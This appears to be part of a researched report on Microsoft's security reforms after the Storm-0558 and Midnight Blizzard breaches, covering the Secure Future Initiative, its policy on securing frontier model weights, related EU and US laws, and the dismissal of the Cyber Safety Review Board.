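A lack of reported thefts is good evidence only if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose someone initially put the chance of a theft at 10%. If the public would learn of a theft nine times out of ten, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 1%. If the public would learn of it only three times out of ten, the estimate should fall only to about 7%. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has published a reliable estimate of how likely a theft was or how likely the public would be to learn of one.

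Microsoft's record suggests that its chance of detecting some kinds of theft was well below nine in ten. Microsoft never detected the theft of the key that Storm-0558 used. The storage link stayed open for almost three years, and the company did not say whether anyone besides Wiz had used it. The size of model weights helps defenders less than it might, because AI developers also routinely move large files around their own networks.

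Even if Microsoft detected a theft, it might not disclose it. The US rule that Bajak described requires listed companies to disclose breaches that could harm their business, which leaves them some judgement about which breaches qualify. Stolen weights might contain no customer's files, so Microsoft might have no customers to notify. But Microsoft disclosed Midnight Blizzard to investors even though it had found no material effect on its operations. That makes it less likely that the company would hide a large theft it knew about, but it isn't evidence about whether a theft went unnoticed.

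## What has Microsoft changed since, and who checks it?

Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security reform programme, on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. It widened the programme in May 2024, a month after the Cyber Safety Review Board published its report on Storm-0558. Microsoft has since rebuilt much of the login system that failed in 2023 and written a policy on securing its own frontier models. Most of the evidence for these changes comes from Microsoft. The US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, and their seats were still empty in November 2026.

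### The Secure Future Initiative

When Microsoft widened the programme, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, including new features. On 13 June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to the US House Homeland Security Committee. He accepted responsibility for every problem the Board had identified and said that security would decide a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) added that security now counted in every employee's performance review.

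The programme has six "pillars", which Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative overview* sets out:

- protecting identities and secrets, such as signing keys
- protecting tenants and isolating production systems
- protecting networks
- protecting the systems engineers use to write and release software
- monitoring and detecting threats
- responding to incidents and fixing flaws faster

Storm-0558 exploited weaknesses now covered by the programme's work on identities and monitoring. The Russian group Midnight Blizzard broke in through a forgotten test account, and the work on tenants is meant to end that kind of neglect. Microsoft says the programme also applies to its AI technology, so these changes should help protect model weights, but it doesn't give separate progress figures for the systems that hold them.

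### Keys, tokens, tenants and logs

By September 2024 Microsoft had moved the keys that sign consumer and business access tokens into hardware security modules, devices that use a key internally without releasing it. The modules also replace the keys automatically, which directly addresses the fault that let Storm-0558 use a seven-year-old key.

A hardware module makes a key hard to copy, but an intruder who took over the signing service might still get it to sign forged tokens. Microsoft therefore began moving the signing services to virtual machines that use confidential computing. Microsoft had never established how Storm-0558 got the key, but its *Securing our future* (2025) described these changes as a defence against the methods the company suspected the group had used.

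The table shows what Microsoft reported about four weaknesses. The November 2025 entries come from Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*.

| Weakness | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly protected signing keys | Keys in hardware modules, replaced automatically | Consumer signing service on confidential machines | About 95% of business signing machines moved too |
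| Inconsistent token checks | 73% of business tokens for Microsoft's own apps checked with standard code | 90% | More than 94% |
| Unused tenants | 5.75 million removed | 6.3 million removed in total | Another 560,000 removed |
| Missing or short-lived logs | Two-year storage for identity system logs | Teams still adopting the two-year minimum elsewhere | Six of seven major log categories meet the storage standard |

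The figures on token checks are encouraging, but an intruder needs only one service that checks tokens badly. Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw of this kind in Entra ID in July 2025, three months after Microsoft reported the 90% figure. Microsoft had not said which services made up the remaining 10%, or whether its measure covered the tokens involved in that flaw.

Microsoft has also taken up two practices the Board had found at its competitors. Its stateful validation objective resembles Google's practice of recording the tokens it issues. In November 2025 Microsoft reported "high coverage for critical tokens" but gave no number. It also reported dividing its signing keys more finely for "many key types", so a stolen key should open fewer accounts. It did not say how many accounts a single key could still open.

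Microsoft gave all its Microsoft 365 customers audit logs that had required a premium licence, and doubled the standard storage period to 180 days. The State Department had caught Storm-0558 with a log of this kind. Microsoft also set up alerts that page its staff when anyone interacts with the systems that hold signing keys.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) gave no new figures for signing keys or log storage. It reported that phishing-resistant multifactor authentication protected 99.97% of pairs of users and devices, and that Microsoft had removed 1.4 million unused applications. Midnight Blizzard had used an account without multifactor authentication and an old application. Microsoft had also cut off public access to more than 732,000 cloud resources. If that work covered research teams' storage, it may reduce the chance of another accident like the one in which Microsoft's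 AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of data.

### How far the programme has got

Microsoft announced in its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) that three objectives had reached their "target state", three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. The announcement did not give the total number of objectives or describe the objectives beyond these 18.

In April 2025 Microsoft counted 28 objectives, with five nearly complete and 11 showing significant progress. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) kept the total at 28 and raised the number showing significant progress to 12. If the total was still 28 in July 2026, ten objectives had not yet made what Microsoft considers significant progress, more than two and a half years after the launch. The total may have changed, though. Microsoft warns that its objectives can shift, and its online list for November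 2025 has 29.

The number of objectives with at least significant progress rose from 16 to 17 to 18 over those three reports. These small increases leave out a good deal of the work within each objective. The July 2026 report was the first to describe any objective as having reached its target. Percentages can also make progress look better or worse than it is. Between April and November 2025, the share of cloud vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed within its target time fell from 73% to 72%, while it was extending the target to more products.

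The Board had suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new cloud features until security improved. By April 2025, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into the programme, which it calls the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected that description because Microsoft had not halted development of its core software, as it had done 22 years earlier for a security drive called Trustworthy Computing. The article also noted that Microsoft was in a "mad rush" to add AI to its products, but judged that the company seemed sincere about improving.

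Robert Joyce, who served on the Board, was more favourable. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to clear out neglected technology and strengthen basic security. His view carries weight because he had helped to investigate the company, but he gave no examples and dated the post 6 April 2024, before Microsoft widened the programme or published any progress figures. Joyce and Thurrott can both be right, since a company this large can put tens of thousands of engineers on security and still keep releasing features. But new features bring new flaws, which the programme then has to find.

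Other specialists have had trouble judging the results. The experts in TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* thought Microsoft had made important changes to its policies and accountability but had more to do. Practical 365's *Practical Protection* said it was "difficult to say from the outside" whether the programme was working. It also described performance evaluations and pay as only "supposed to be" tied to security.

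### The new policy on model weights

In October 2023 Microsoft did not specify its stricter controls for highly capable models. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary report published by the OECD, gives a somewhat fuller account of its protections. It repeats the company's 2023 sentence on encrypting weights, but without the words "where applicable". Microsoft also said there that it applied least-privilege rules to its AI environments and granted access only when staff needed it. In 2023 it had explicitly applied such a rule only to datacentre buildings.

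Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) contains the stricter controls. Under it, Microsoft tests its most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a destructive cyberattack, and rates each risk as low, medium, high or critical. The rating before safeguards are applied determines how well Microsoft must protect the model's weights.

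A high-risk model gets security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". Microsoft's examples include letting only core research, safety and security teams access the most capable models' weights, encrypting the weights, and hiring or assigning testers to try to steal them. This is a clear advance on 2023, when Microsoft did not say which attackers it was defending against or who could access the weights.

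Microsoft promises its "highest level" of security for a critical-risk model, but it admits that the necessary methods need more work. It says they will "likely" include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. Because the weight files are so large, even an intruder with full access would need a long time to copy a model over a limited connection, which would give defenders longer to notice.

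Models rated low or medium get "robust baseline security protection", which Microsoft does not define. A model can be very valuable to a thief without being especially dangerous, so some commercially important weights get only this undefined protection. The framework also does not mention using confidential computing for weights, although Microsoft now uses it to protect signing keys.

The February 2026 revision of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps almost the same wording on high-risk and critical-risk security. Its main changes are to add loss of control and harmful manipulation to the abilities Microsoft tracks, and to change which models the company assesses. Microsoft previously assessed models it expected to have frontier capabilities and any trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. It now assesses models covered by frontier AI laws, naming those of the EU,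 California and New York.

Both versions of the framework mainly cover models that Microsoft develops. The 2026 version also covers another company's model if Microsoft trains it further using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The framework doesn't seem to cover OpenAI models that Microsoft only hosts, although OpenAI's were the main frontier weights Microsoft held in 2023.

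### The RAND levels and state hackers

In the 2026 framework Microsoft says it uses RAND's security levels "as a benchmark" for protecting unreleased weights, but it does not say which level it aims for or has reached. The levels come from the report on securing model weights by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. Each describes the strongest attacker that a developer's security could probably stop:

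1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort.
3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state hacking groups.
5. Those groups' top-priority operations.

Microsoft's high-risk standard closely matches RAND's description of level 3, which is meant to withstand an attack by roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. Level 4 is meant to withstand about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million and the help of a state.

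Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard are both state-linked groups, so Microsoft does not promise, in its standard for high-risk models, to stop the kinds of attacker that have already broken into the company. But state hackers often use simple methods. Midnight Blizzard began by guessing a password, which security well below level 4 could have prevented. Storm-0558 would be harder to stop. Limiting the weights to a few research teams would help if the intruders had taken over an ordinary employee's account, but much less if they could forge a token in the name of a researcher on one of those teams.

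Criminals are also becoming more capable. In July 2026 Microsoft wrote that attackers were using frontier models to find vulnerabilities and link them into longer attacks faster than people could. A standard of protecting against "most cybercrime groups" therefore requires stronger defences each year, even if its wording stays the same.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, which Microsoft signed in 2025. Under the Code, a developer must state which attackers it means to withstand, including outside criminals, insiders and any others it expects. Microsoft would find it hard to leave out state hackers. The Code also lists measures for protecting weights, such as keeping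 a register of every device that stores them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering. The law does not set a minimum level of security. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, largely follows California's.

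Whether these laws bind Microsoft depends on the model. California requires companies to publish a framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Microsoft easily meets the revenue test, and it has tied its framework to all three laws, which suggests it expects them to apply to its own models. For OpenAI's models, the duties fall mainly on OpenAI as the developer, even where Microsoft runs the servers.

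The laws also differ on when a developer must report a theft. The EU Code requires a developer to report the theft of weights to the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of it. California's law requires a developer to report a theft to the state, as a "critical safety incident," only if it leads to death or injury. Neither rule helps if the developer never notices the theft, as happened with Microsoft's signing key.

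### Outside checks

Microsoft told the OECD that outside assessors check its products against security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. The security section of its 2023 statement did not cite these audits. They are worth having, but Microsoft's cloud already held such certificates when Storm-0558 broke in. The framework for frontier models also provides for internal audit and oversight by Microsoft's board, neither of which is independent of the company.

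Public scorings of AI companies add little about the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft some credit for protecting weights, but they looked only at disclosures up to the end of 2024, before the framework existed. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, one of the best-known scorings, left Microsoft out of both its 2025 editions. Stelling and colleagues (2025) included Microsoft in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which marked twelve companies' policies against 65 risk-management criteria. No company scored above 35%. Like the 2023 Cambridge scorecard, all these scorings rate what companies publish, and the researchers did not test any company's defences.

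The Board had been able to go further by questioning Microsoft and its competitors about specific failures. In January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all its members, along with those of other advisory committees. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The Board was then in the early stages of reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

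The following month a homeland security official told senators that the department would re-establish the Board "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In May a group of senators urged the department to do so in a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2025). The Board was still empty when Microsoft's email service failed around the world for most of a day in November 2026. Officials did not link the failure to hackers. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, noted that Microsoft wrote its own account of what had gone wrong. After Storm-0558, Microsoft had corrected its mistaken explanation of the stolen key only after the Board repeatedly asked about it.

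Members of Congress have proposed replacements. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a federal board that would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill followed in November, proposing a board that would cover both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).
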